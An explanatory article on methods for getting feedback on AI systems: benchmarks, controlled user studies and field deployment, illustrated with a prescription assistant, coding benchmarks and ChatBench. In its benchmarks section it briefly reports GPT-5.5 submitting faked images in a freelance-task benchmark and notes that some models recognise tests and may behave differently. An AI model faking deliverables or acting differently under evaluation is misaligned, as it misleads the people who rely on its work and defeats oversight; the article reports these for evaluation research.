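# Methods for eliciting feedback on AI systems: benchmarks, controlled user studies and field deployment

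## Three sources of feedback and what each one observes

Feedback on an AI system is information about how well it works that its developers, buyers or users can act on. Most of it comes from three sources. A benchmark tests the system on a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule, without real users. In a controlled user study, researchers recruit people to do set tasks and usually assign them at random to different conditions, such as working with or without the system. In field deployment, real users use the system for real work, with real consequences.

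Feedback takes several forms. For example, an assistant might read the patient's record whenever a clinician writes a prescription, and warn if the drug or dose looks dangerous. A benchmark of 500 old prescriptions produces a score, say that the assistant caught 92% of the errors that pharmacists had marked. A user study measures an effect, say that doctors let through a third fewer errors with the assistant than without it. On the ward, a nurse may complain that warnings arrive after the drug has left the pharmacy. People also give feedback without meaning to. An observer may notice a workaround that nobody would have thought to write a scoring rule for. Busy doctors type "none" into the allergy field because the order form will not let them continue while it is empty, and the assistant then checks the order against an incorrect allergy list.

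### The chain from input to outcome

Six links connect the prescription to the patient's health. The input is the patient's record and the new order. The AI output is a warning or no warning. The user's reading of that output is whether the clinician notices the warning and what they take it to mean. The decision is whether to keep, change or cancel the order. Other people turn the decision into an action when the pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it. The outcome is what happens to the patient. The decision workflow is the part of this sequence in which people gather information, receive advice, decide and carry out the decision.

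Health informatics already has a chain of this kind, the "information value chain" that Coiera describes in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*. It runs from a user's interaction with a system to the real-world outcome, with separate benefits and costs at each stage. Bowden and Coiera (2017) apply it to shared health records in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*. A clinician must open the record, find information, make a decision and start a process, such as ordering a test, before an outcome can change. Each step depends on the one before it and may not happen.

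Some invented numbers show how much this matters. For a dangerous order,

P(harm averted) = P(warning) × P(clinician reads it properly) × P(order changes) × P(change reaches the patient in time),

where each probability assumes that the previous step went well. Say the assistant warns about 90% of dangerous orders, clinicians read 60% of the warnings properly, half of those readings lead to a changed order, and 95% of the changes arrive in time. The product is about 0.26, so the assistant averts roughly a quarter of the dangerous doses. A better model that warns about 99% of them lifts this to 28%. Keeping the old model and getting clinicians to read 80% of the warnings lifts it to 34%. A benchmark would register only the first of these improvements. (The calculation leaves out false warnings, which have costs of their own.)

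A good result at one link is therefore weak evidence about the next. *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, the handbook that contains Coiera's chapter, gives the example of a telehealth service that connects doctors with patients at home. Use and patient satisfaction may be high while survival does not improve. That need not be a failure, since the service still spares patients a journey. But if the aim was better outcomes, the chain helps to locate the fault. Elsewhere, the handbook lists possible causes: the system had too many alerts, the alerts were inaccurate, or the team was too short-staffed to change how it worked. In its worked example, the problem lies in putting decisions into practice.

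*Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also uses the chain to separate two kinds of measure. A process measure captures how well people did the work, for instance whether the clinician checked kidney function before signing. An outcome measure captures what happened in the end. Outcomes matter more, but they are harder to attribute to the AI. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) say that any clinical trial faces this difficulty, because a measure such as mortality has more clinical meaning but may also be affected by many other factors.

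### What each method fixes, observes and leaves out

A method observes a link if it produces data about that link, and fixes a link if the investigator decides in advance what will happen there.

| Link | Prescription assistant | Benchmark | Controlled user study | Field deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Record and new order | Fixed | Usually fixed | Varies with real work |
| AI output | Warning or silence | Observed | Observed, or fixed if researchers script it | Observed if the system keeps logs |
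| User's reading | Clinician notices and interprets the warning | Missing | Observed through questions or recordings | Mostly hidden unless someone watches or asks |
| Decision | Keep, change or cancel | Missing | Observed | Observed if the system keeps logs |
| Action | Pharmacy dispenses, nurse gives the drug | Missing | Missing or acted out | Observable, often in separate records |
| Outcome | Patient recovers or comes to harm | Missing | Usually missing | Observable, but late and with many causes |

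Whoever builds a benchmark decides what the record contains. McKinney and colleagues warn against including too much. For example, a test case for a system that identifies sepsis should not mention the antibiotics that doctors gave later, because they reveal the answer. The benchmark record can also be too tidy, since it may include a current weight and a recent kidney test that the real record lacks at the moment of signing.

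A controlled user study also observes how participants read the AI's output and what they decide, which it usually sets out to measure. Researchers still determine much of the situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of how people rely on AI advice, found that 45% of the studies did not use tasks relevant to the participants' expertise, and that about a third simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Researchers who simulate the AI invent the second link, its output, as well as the first.

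In field deployment all six links operate, but years of real use can produce very little feedback if nobody records them. A log can record that a clinician dismissed a warning after two seconds, but not why. Bowden and Coiera reviewed 22 studies of shared records in emergency and other unplanned care, some covering millions of patients. They judged that none measured the effect on the quality or safety of care, although a few counted admissions or readmissions. They called the evidence of benefit weak, largely because nobody had looked for it.

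Real use can reveal faults in the input. According to the same review, 36% of clinicians in Scotland had met cases in which the medicines in the shared record did not match the patient's own account, so either the record or the patient was wrong. A benchmark built from those records alone would have missed these faults, because it would have used the recorded list as the correct answer.

Published evidence on medical AI covers accuracy more than effects on patients. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 products on the European market and sorted the papers about them into six levels, from technical feasibility to effects on society. Of 421 papers that an earlier review had not covered, 57% reported the software's standalone accuracy. About 24% reached level three or higher, but level three covers only whether the software improves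 a radiologist's diagnosis, so some of these papers did not measure effects on patients. The search ended in March 2023, before two large breast-screening trials appeared. Research on treatment decisions shows a similar pattern. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 4 of 26 such studies defined effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes, one of them a randomised trial that counted asthma attacks.

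### Where the three-way division comes from

This division is older than today's AI assistants. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, use reusable test collections, user studies and online evaluation, and *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) applies the same three methods to AI systems in general. Test collections allow exact repetition but rely on a simplified picture of the user. User studies capture real interaction, but they are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce because participants tire and learn during the study. Online evaluation draws on many real users, but the investigator has little control over them, and a bad new version can do damage before anyone withdraws it. Balog and Zhai propose complementing all three methods with simulated users, which are programs that imitate people.

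Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films or products, inherited the scheme. Eichinger and Lamichhane (2022), in *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on Their Algorithms*, cite sources for it going back to 2004. They also cite six papers in which offline and online evaluation gave different results. They find this unsurprising because an offline test evaluates only the algorithm, while an online test evaluates the whole system that contains it. In their classification, user studies can be offline or online, since a researcher can run one in a laboratory or inside a working service.

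Some methods also fall between these three sources. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), on information access experiments, treats control and realism as a continuum from tightly controlled experiments to real systems with real users. In medicine, McKinney and colleagues mention tiers of evidence that start with benchmarks on past cases, continue with silent runs (the system processes live cases but clinicians do not see its output) and end with randomised comparison against routine care.

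In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) arrived at three levels while working on a different problem: how to test whether people can understand a model.

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. Participants might see an explanation and an input, and have to predict the model's output.
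- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in for clarity, such as how few features the model relies on.

From the first level to the third, evaluation becomes less expensive but further removed from the real task. Predicting the model's output is a proxy for the decision the person would really have to make. The levels match the three sources of feedback only roughly. The third resembles a benchmark and the second is a kind of user study, but the first includes any experiment in which experts do the exact task, wherever it takes place. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the levels to inform one another. They consider a formal measure most appropriate for types of model already validated in experiments with people.

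In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) point out that a benchmark can replace the real task, the real measure of success, or both. The benchmark for the prescription assistant replaces both, using last year's orders instead of next month's and agreement with a pharmacist instead of patient safety.

The psychologist Joseph McGrath gave the standard reason for combining methods, which is that no single method maximises control and precise measurement, realism, and generalisability across people and settings all at once. If forty doctors review the same prescription in a controlled study, their answers are easy to compare, but they are not treating the patient. A month-long deployment on one ward is realistic, but the result may depend heavily on that ward's chief pharmacist. A benchmark built from the orders of thirty hospitals has breadth,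 but no clinician takes part in the test. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes the same trade-off in experiments on harm to users, where highly contrived designs give better insight into causes but may not extend to real use.

The conflict McGrath describes is a tendency, and Liao and Xiao note that realism does not always come at the expense of control and generalizability. A field trial, which randomly assigns access within live work, recovers much of the control, but its results may still apply only to the places that took part.

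### Three kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standard terms from social science for studies that give some people access to an AI and withhold it from others. Three of them are useful for all the methods.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. If a study of the prescription assistant counts how many warnings doctors accept, a doctor who accepts every warning gets a perfect score, even though accepting the wrong ones is bad prescribing.

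Internal validity concerns whether the AI or something else caused the difference. If a ward introduces the assistant in the same month that it hires a second pharmacist, either change could explain a fall in errors. Random assignment solves this problem in principle, but the guidelines list ways that AI studies can lose this protection, including when control participants secretly use a chatbot or developers update the model halfway through the study.

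External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. A finding from medical students with short, clean cases may not hold for a consultant working at night. The guidelines recommend treating a single study as evidence about one combination of users, task and model.

A related concept, ecological validity, is how well a laboratory result carries over to a particular real situation. Liao and Xiao take three dimensions of it from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler: the setting, the materials and the response. A study of the assistant could use real patient records on a real ward and still fail on the response dimension if it asked doctors to rate each warning from one to five, when their job is to decide whether to sign.

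### Known problems and unknown problems

How often a known problem occurs and what unlisted problems exist are separate questions, but an answer to the first can easily be mistaken for an answer to the second. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty, which an investigator can quantify, from incompleteness, which comes from a gap in how people formulated the problem. They argue that for complex tasks, no one can write a complete list of the scenarios in which a system may fail.

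A benchmark can measure how often a known problem occurs because it supplies a definition of the problem, a way to recognise it and the total number of cases. If the assistant misses none of 300 dangerous drug combinations, the true miss rate for combinations of that sort is probably below 1% (with no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n). This result does not cover types of failure that are absent from the cases, and adding another 3,000 cases from the same source would not change that.

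The chance of finding a problem rises with the number of uses observed. If the problem arises independently in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose doctors type the false "none" into the allergy field once in 1,000 orders. A user study with 400 orders would have about a one-in-three chance of including an example. In practice the chance is lower, because participants are not rushing to the next patient and have little reason to enter a false answer. At a hospital that handles 20,000 orders a month, there would be about twenty examples a month. The benchmark would include none, because nobody fills in the form and p is therefore zero.

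Those twenty cases become feedback only if someone notices them, and the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many there are, since ten complaints may reflect ten incidents or a thousand. Once an observer has spotted the habit, the developer can search the logs for allergy fields that changed to "none" within a minute of an order, compare them with what patients report, and add records with false entries to the benchmark.

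## Benchmarks: scoring a system on fixed cases

Benchmarking a system means choosing cases, writing down what counts as a good answer, running the system on every case, grading the output and averaging the grades. The choices at each step affect what the score means.

### From cases to a score

The cases usually come from past work, such as last year's prescriptions or old requests to a software project. Preparing them well takes time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition that tests whether an AI's change to a program is good enough for the program's maintainers to accept. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build it and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

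Some cases need only one right answer. What people did at the time is an obvious source for that answer, though it may be wrong. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark, reports that in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project originally made. During one audit, an AI agent found a security hole in the original code.

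When many different answers are acceptable, the builder writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. FrontierCode treats some criteria as blockers: a maintainer would reject a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Each rubric's writer tries to cheat it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to check that the rubric doesn't wrongly reject it.

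Running the system sounds mechanical, but a score belongs to a model together with its settings, tools, budget and safeguards. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at the "High" effort setting and $44.70 at "Max", according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The Max setting also scored lower than the cheaper "Xhigh" one. Safeguards create another choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused requests that its safeguards flagged. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or send the question to an older model, so the same model could get two different scores. (Some models can also recognise a test, and may behave differently in it.)

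Programs can grade work that has a checkable result, such as code that must pass a set of tests. FrontierCode also takes the tests that the AI wrote and runs them on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes does not detect the bug. Experts can judge what a program cannot, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model as the grader.

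AI graders can be badly wrong about how good work is. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, relies on human graders for this reason. When its developers tried AI graders, the graders overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D object, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order, so they might help a developer choose between two versions, but not decide whether either is good enough to sell.

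### The standard error of a score

Even with perfect grading, a score depends partly on which cases the builder happened to pick. If a system passes a proportion p of n independent cases, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 cases is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about twice that on either side, or 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

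A developer who runs two versions on the same cases can do better, because only the cases on which the versions disagree matter. Suppose a new version of the prescription assistant passes 30 cases that the old one failed, and fails 15 that the old one passed. Its score rises from 80% to 83%. With b = 30 and c = 15, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

or about 1.3 points. The gain is 3 points plus or minus 2.6, which is probably real. Had each version faced its own 500 cases, the margin would have been almost 5 points and the same gain could easily have been luck.

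Published rankings often rest on smaller differences. On the previous version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3%. These scores cover 100 tasks and average five runs of each, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks. Averaging reduces the chance variation between runs but not the variation due to the choice of tasks. Because FrontierCode gives partial credit, the formula gives only an upper limit on the standard error, here about 5 points. A gap of 1.3 points is weak evidence about which model is better, unless the task-by-task results show a consistent advantage.

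The formula also assumes that the cases are a fair sample of the work, which a larger number of cases does not ensure.

### What benchmarks do well

A developer can run the same 500 cases on every new version overnight. If the score drops, the developer can read the failed answers to see what went wrong. For example, one FrontierCode task is to write a helper function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, but printed the remaining lines directly. The output looks the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, most of the message will still go to the old place.

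Benchmarks can also test an assistant on rare and dangerous cases without harming patients if it makes mistakes. A hospital might see a particular lethal drug combination once every three years, but a benchmark can include forty examples of it.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, asked 19 people in research, product development and policy how they used benchmarks. All of them used scores to compare models. One said that when a score fell, the team went back to find a mistake or undo a change. Another called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. For academics, a better score was often enough, since a paper whose method did not beat the benchmark might not get published.

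People who worked on products and policy were more cautious about good scores. They could reject a model for a low score, but a high score alone did not persuade them to deploy it. One research scientist got "very nervous" when colleagues wanted to launch on the strength of a benchmark, because nobody could know how people would use the model. Several participants had built their own tests for their intended use, while one company preferred to check outputs by hand. The sample is small and entirely American, and the interviews date from September 2024, but the practice of building private tests has continued. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story that also serves as marketing, describes how the coding company Cursor built its own benchmark after public scores stopped matching what developers thought of the models.

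If the prescription assistant warns about only 40% of dangerous orders, its warnings can prevent at most 40% of the harm, which may be reason enough to reject it. A high warning rate raises that limit, but how much harm the warnings actually prevent also depends on the later steps between the warning and the outcome.

### Where the feedback goes wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. The model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so correcting a score requires knowing the size of both errors.

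Lu and colleagues, who were promoting their own benchmark, FrontierCode, give examples of tests misgrading code. A test may require the exact wording of an error message, or may check so little that a wrong solution passes. They report that FrontierCode's rate of accepting wrong solutions is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark.

Cognition does not publish the FrontierCode tasks, to prevent leaks, and it gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. Epoch AI's verdict on FrontierCode 1.1 is "Not enough info". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the group graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

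Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, a problem known as saturation. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports seven models' scores on an older and a newer version of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use the command line.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
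| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

On the older version, the top six models score within five points of each other, and Cognition's own SWE-2 leads. On the newer one, SWE-2 scores less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. When a benchmark is saturated, a large share of the top models' remaining failures may also be errors in the answer key, from which the developer learns nothing about the model.

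An average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Say the prescription assistant catches 460 of 500 errors, or 92%. Suppose 25 of those errors involve children and it catches only 15 of them. Its rate is then 60% for children and almost 94% for adults. Reporting the groups separately helps, but with only 25 cases, the margin of error on the children's score is about 19 points either way. The builder needs to collect extra cases for small groups from the start.

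Someone has already selected the relevant facts in a benchmark case, and this problem is the hardest to see from the scores. A multiple-choice medical question gives the symptoms that matter and the possible answers, whereas a doctor has to work out what to ask. One researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed had found that results on such questions did not carry over well to the clinic. Coding benchmarks can have the same fault. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that specifies which functions to leave out, how to treat unusual inputs and how much faster the new program must run. By contrast, one case in Cursor's own benchmark consists of an error report and the word "fix".

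### Can a benchmark be made enough like work?

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that better test items would not be enough. According to their abstract, they see a recurring gap between good scores and usefulness across 28 cases of AI in use in education, healthcare, software and law. They trace the gap to three faults. "Proxy displacement" means that an easy measure takes the place of the real goal, as when fluent writing counts as correct writing. "Temporal collapse" means that evaluators treat performance with the AI today as evidence of lasting ability. "Distributional concealment" means that averages hide poor results for some groups.

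They propose measuring utility instead, which they define as

U = C_after − C_before,

where C is a list of measures of what a person can achieve. The "before" term can be the person's ability before they ever used the AI, or their unaided ability at the same point in time. Suppose a doctor caught 7 in 10 dangerous orders before the assistant arrived. A year later she catches 9 with it, but only 6 when it is switched off. The assistant's immediate help is worth 3 orders in 10, yet her own ability has fallen by 1.

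The cases support the claim that a system can score well and still produce poor results. They do not show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample of deployments. Some have little to do with generative AI, the paper's subject. One is a hospital model that was built to predict sepsis and missed 67% of cases, and another is COMPAS, a tool that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The paper also cites the finding that about 40% of solutions from code generators contained security vulnerabilities. That figure came from running GitHub Copilot on prepared programming scenarios without users, so it is itself a useful benchmark result.

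This suggests a reply to Mondal and Bhardwaj. Developers can add security checks to a coding benchmark and report a medical benchmark's results for each group of patients, which would solve much of the proxy and averaging problems. They can't fix temporal collapse this way, because a benchmark contains no person whose skills could grow or decline. Three recent benchmarks show how far developers can get with the other problems.

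**FrontierCode 2.0** is meant to correct the over-detailed instructions of earlier coding tests. Its requests are incomplete, as real ones are, and its rubric includes requirements that a good programmer would infer. For instance, a request may mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough solution fixes both. When Cognition launched it in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, so the gap between the two models grew from about 5 points to 22. The new tasks are also larger, so the drop is not all due to the incomplete requests.

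Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison is not quite fair, because Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at a higher setting. Cognition describes the benchmark as its best attempt yet to evaluate user experience. But the maintainers set their criteria in advance, and no user explains what they meant or has to work with the code a year later.

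**The Remote Labor Index** tests AI systems on whole jobs. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects range from architecture to audio production, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

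The best system completed 2.5% of projects successfully when the index appeared in October 2025. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise came from better supporting software, including a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about 6 points, so the lead is not explained by which projects happened to be chosen.

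The pass mark matters as much as the realism of the tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The leading models met 65% of the rubric on average, but a graphic that meets two-thirds of a rubric may still not be good enough to publish. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

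**Microsoft's diagnostic benchmark** withholds facts that other medical benchmarks provide upfront. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how it turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The benchmark also counts the cost of visits and tests, which discourages ordering every test.

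Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft published results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system diagnosed 83% of cases correctly. Generalist doctors diagnosed 36% with reference materials and 22% without, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On a set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

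Because the cases stay the same, Microsoft could also change the underlying model and see what difference it made. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger models and that the panel added further gains.

These are strong results for a system that has to choose its own questions. The comparison with doctors is weaker, because hospitals normally send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and Microsoft tested neither. The consultation is also easier than a real one in some ways, because the gatekeeper can supply details that a patient might forget, such as when the pain started, and no other patients are waiting.

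The benchmark also compares the AI with doctors, although a hospital would more likely give the AI to doctors to use. A doctor might dismiss a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. Researchers can study this by having people answer benchmark questions with a model's help, as in the ChatBench experiment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft's simulation did not establish any effect on patients. To investigate that, Microsoft intends to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

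## Controlled user studies: assigned tasks and random assignment

A hospital can find out what doctors do with the prescription assistant by giving them old orders to review, some with the assistant and some without, and counting the dangerous orders they miss. Most controlled user studies are variations on this plan.

### Participants, tasks and conditions

Online workers are cheap and quick to recruit, and they suit tasks that need no special training. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid workers $5 for about 25 minutes of answering questions with a chatbot, plus ten cents for each correct answer. Experts cost much more. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid programmers $150 an hour.

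If everyone gets the same task, researchers can compare results directly. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, in which programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Becker and colleagues instead let programmers bring tasks from their own projects. These tasks are closer to real work, but they vary in difficulty, so the study needs many of them to average out the differences.

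Chance then decides who works under which condition. In a between-subject design, each participant works in only one condition, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subject design, each participant works in both, so the researchers can compare people with themselves. This removes much of the noise that comes from some people simply being better at the task. If scores have a standard deviation σ and each condition has n scores, the standard error of the difference is

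σ√(2/n) between subjects, and σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n) within subjects,

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. Say doctors' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two groups of 50 doctors give a standard error of 3 points. If one group of 50 works in both conditions and ρ is 0.6, the standard error is 1.9 points, with half as many doctors.

When each participant works under both conditions, the first can affect the second. A doctor who has seen the assistant flag doses for kidney problems may keep checking kidney function after the researchers switch the assistant off. Researchers usually randomize the order, which spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the conditions but doesn't stop participants from applying what they learned from the assistant.

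A full comparison measures the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "augmentation" as the pair doing better than the person alone, and "synergy" as the pair doing better than either alone. If doctors catch 70% of dangerous orders, the assistant 92%, and doctors with the assistant 85%, the result is augmentation but not synergy. Where the law requires a doctor to sign, the hospital may care only about augmentation.

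### Measuring reliance

Accuracy and time are fairly simple to record, but trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, so researchers ask participants about it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, describes a study in which participants rated the AI's helpfulness after each of 30 decisions. Reliance is behaviour, and its simplest measure is adherence, the share of the advice that people follow. Since some of it may be bad, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* treats correct reliance as a separate measure.

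Suppose two groups of doctors each review 100 orders and decide whether to approve them. The assistant gives good advice on 80 orders and bad advice on 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows good advice | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Follows bad advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Adherence | 92% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 64 + 16 = 80 |

Both groups get 80 orders right, but Group A accepts nearly all of the assistant's advice, including most of the bad advice. Group B seems more discerning, but its figures could also come from doctors who ignore the assistant and are right 80% of the time on their own.

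To tell whether advice influenced people's decisions, researchers can ask them to decide first, show them the advice, and let them decide again. In the part of ChatBench that used this design, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers after talking to the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who first answered 50% of the questions correctly would finish with 72% correct. Deciding first may itself change how people use the advice, so Chang and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could use the chatbot immediately.

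### ChatBench: the same questions with and without people

Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, covering mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. They used two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each model first answered every question 50 times by itself.

The main study then randomly assigned each of 650 online workers a subject, a batch of questions and a model. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. An "answer-first" group had to try each of the nine unaided before opening the chat, while a "direct-to-AI" group could open it at once. Participants could not paste the question into the chat and had to type it themselves.

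Working alone, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI group and 5 in the answer-first group. The answer-first results, in per cent correct, show that it closed from both sides:

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
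| High-school maths | 85 | 73 | 64 | 64 |
| College maths | 73 | 52 | 41 | 48 |
| Physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 78 | 49 | 74 |

GPT-4o lost accuracy mainly because of what people typed. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant answered incorrectly a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the participant had asked a slightly different question or left out information needed to solve the problem.

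Llama made more mistakes, so people had more to correct. They sometimes chose the right answer even when Llama was wrong, or got it to answer correctly by asking differently.

Some of the shrinkage is simple arithmetic. Suppose people end up right a fraction f of the time when the AI gives them a right answer, and a fraction r of the time when it gives them a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability q, then

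accuracy = qf + (1 − q)r.

Two models whose q differs by 25 points therefore produce results that differ by 25 × (f − r) points, as long as people treat both models alike. With f = 0.9 and r = 0.5, that is 10 points. The results differ by the full 25 points only if people copy every answer. For Group B in the earlier table, f and r are both 0.8, so a better assistant would not change the results.

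The benchmark also poorly predicted which questions people using the AI would get wrong. Across questions, the correlation between the AI's benchmark accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If the two sets of answers had come from the same distribution, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

The gap between a model's score on its own and the score of people using it also depended on how the researchers tested the model. The gap averaged 21 points when the model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, and 10 points when it could answer freely.

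The ban on pasting probably contributed to these differences. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that real users usually have a question in mind, with no text to copy. That seems right for a patient describing a pain, but less so for a programmer with an error message on the screen. The 5-point gap applies only to these two models and these questions, but a developer choosing between a cheap and an expensive model has good reason to run the same kind of test.

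### Proxy tasks and stated preferences

Chang and colleagues assessed participants by their answers, but researchers who study AI explanations have often used easier measures, such as whether participants can predict what the AI will say or which version they prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether those measures lead to the same conclusions as actual decisions.

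Participants looked at photos of meals with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Its explanation was either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and made the judgement themselves.

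People who did the proxy task preferred the example photos, by 62% to 38%. In the decision task, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people decided correctly 63% of the time with example photos and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. When it was right, there was no significant difference (78% and 81%).

A designer who asked the decision-makers which explanation they liked would therefore have picked the one that let more errors through. In the proxy task, however, people preferred the better explanation. Their performance scores didn't distinguish the two, since they predicted the AI's answer equally well with both.

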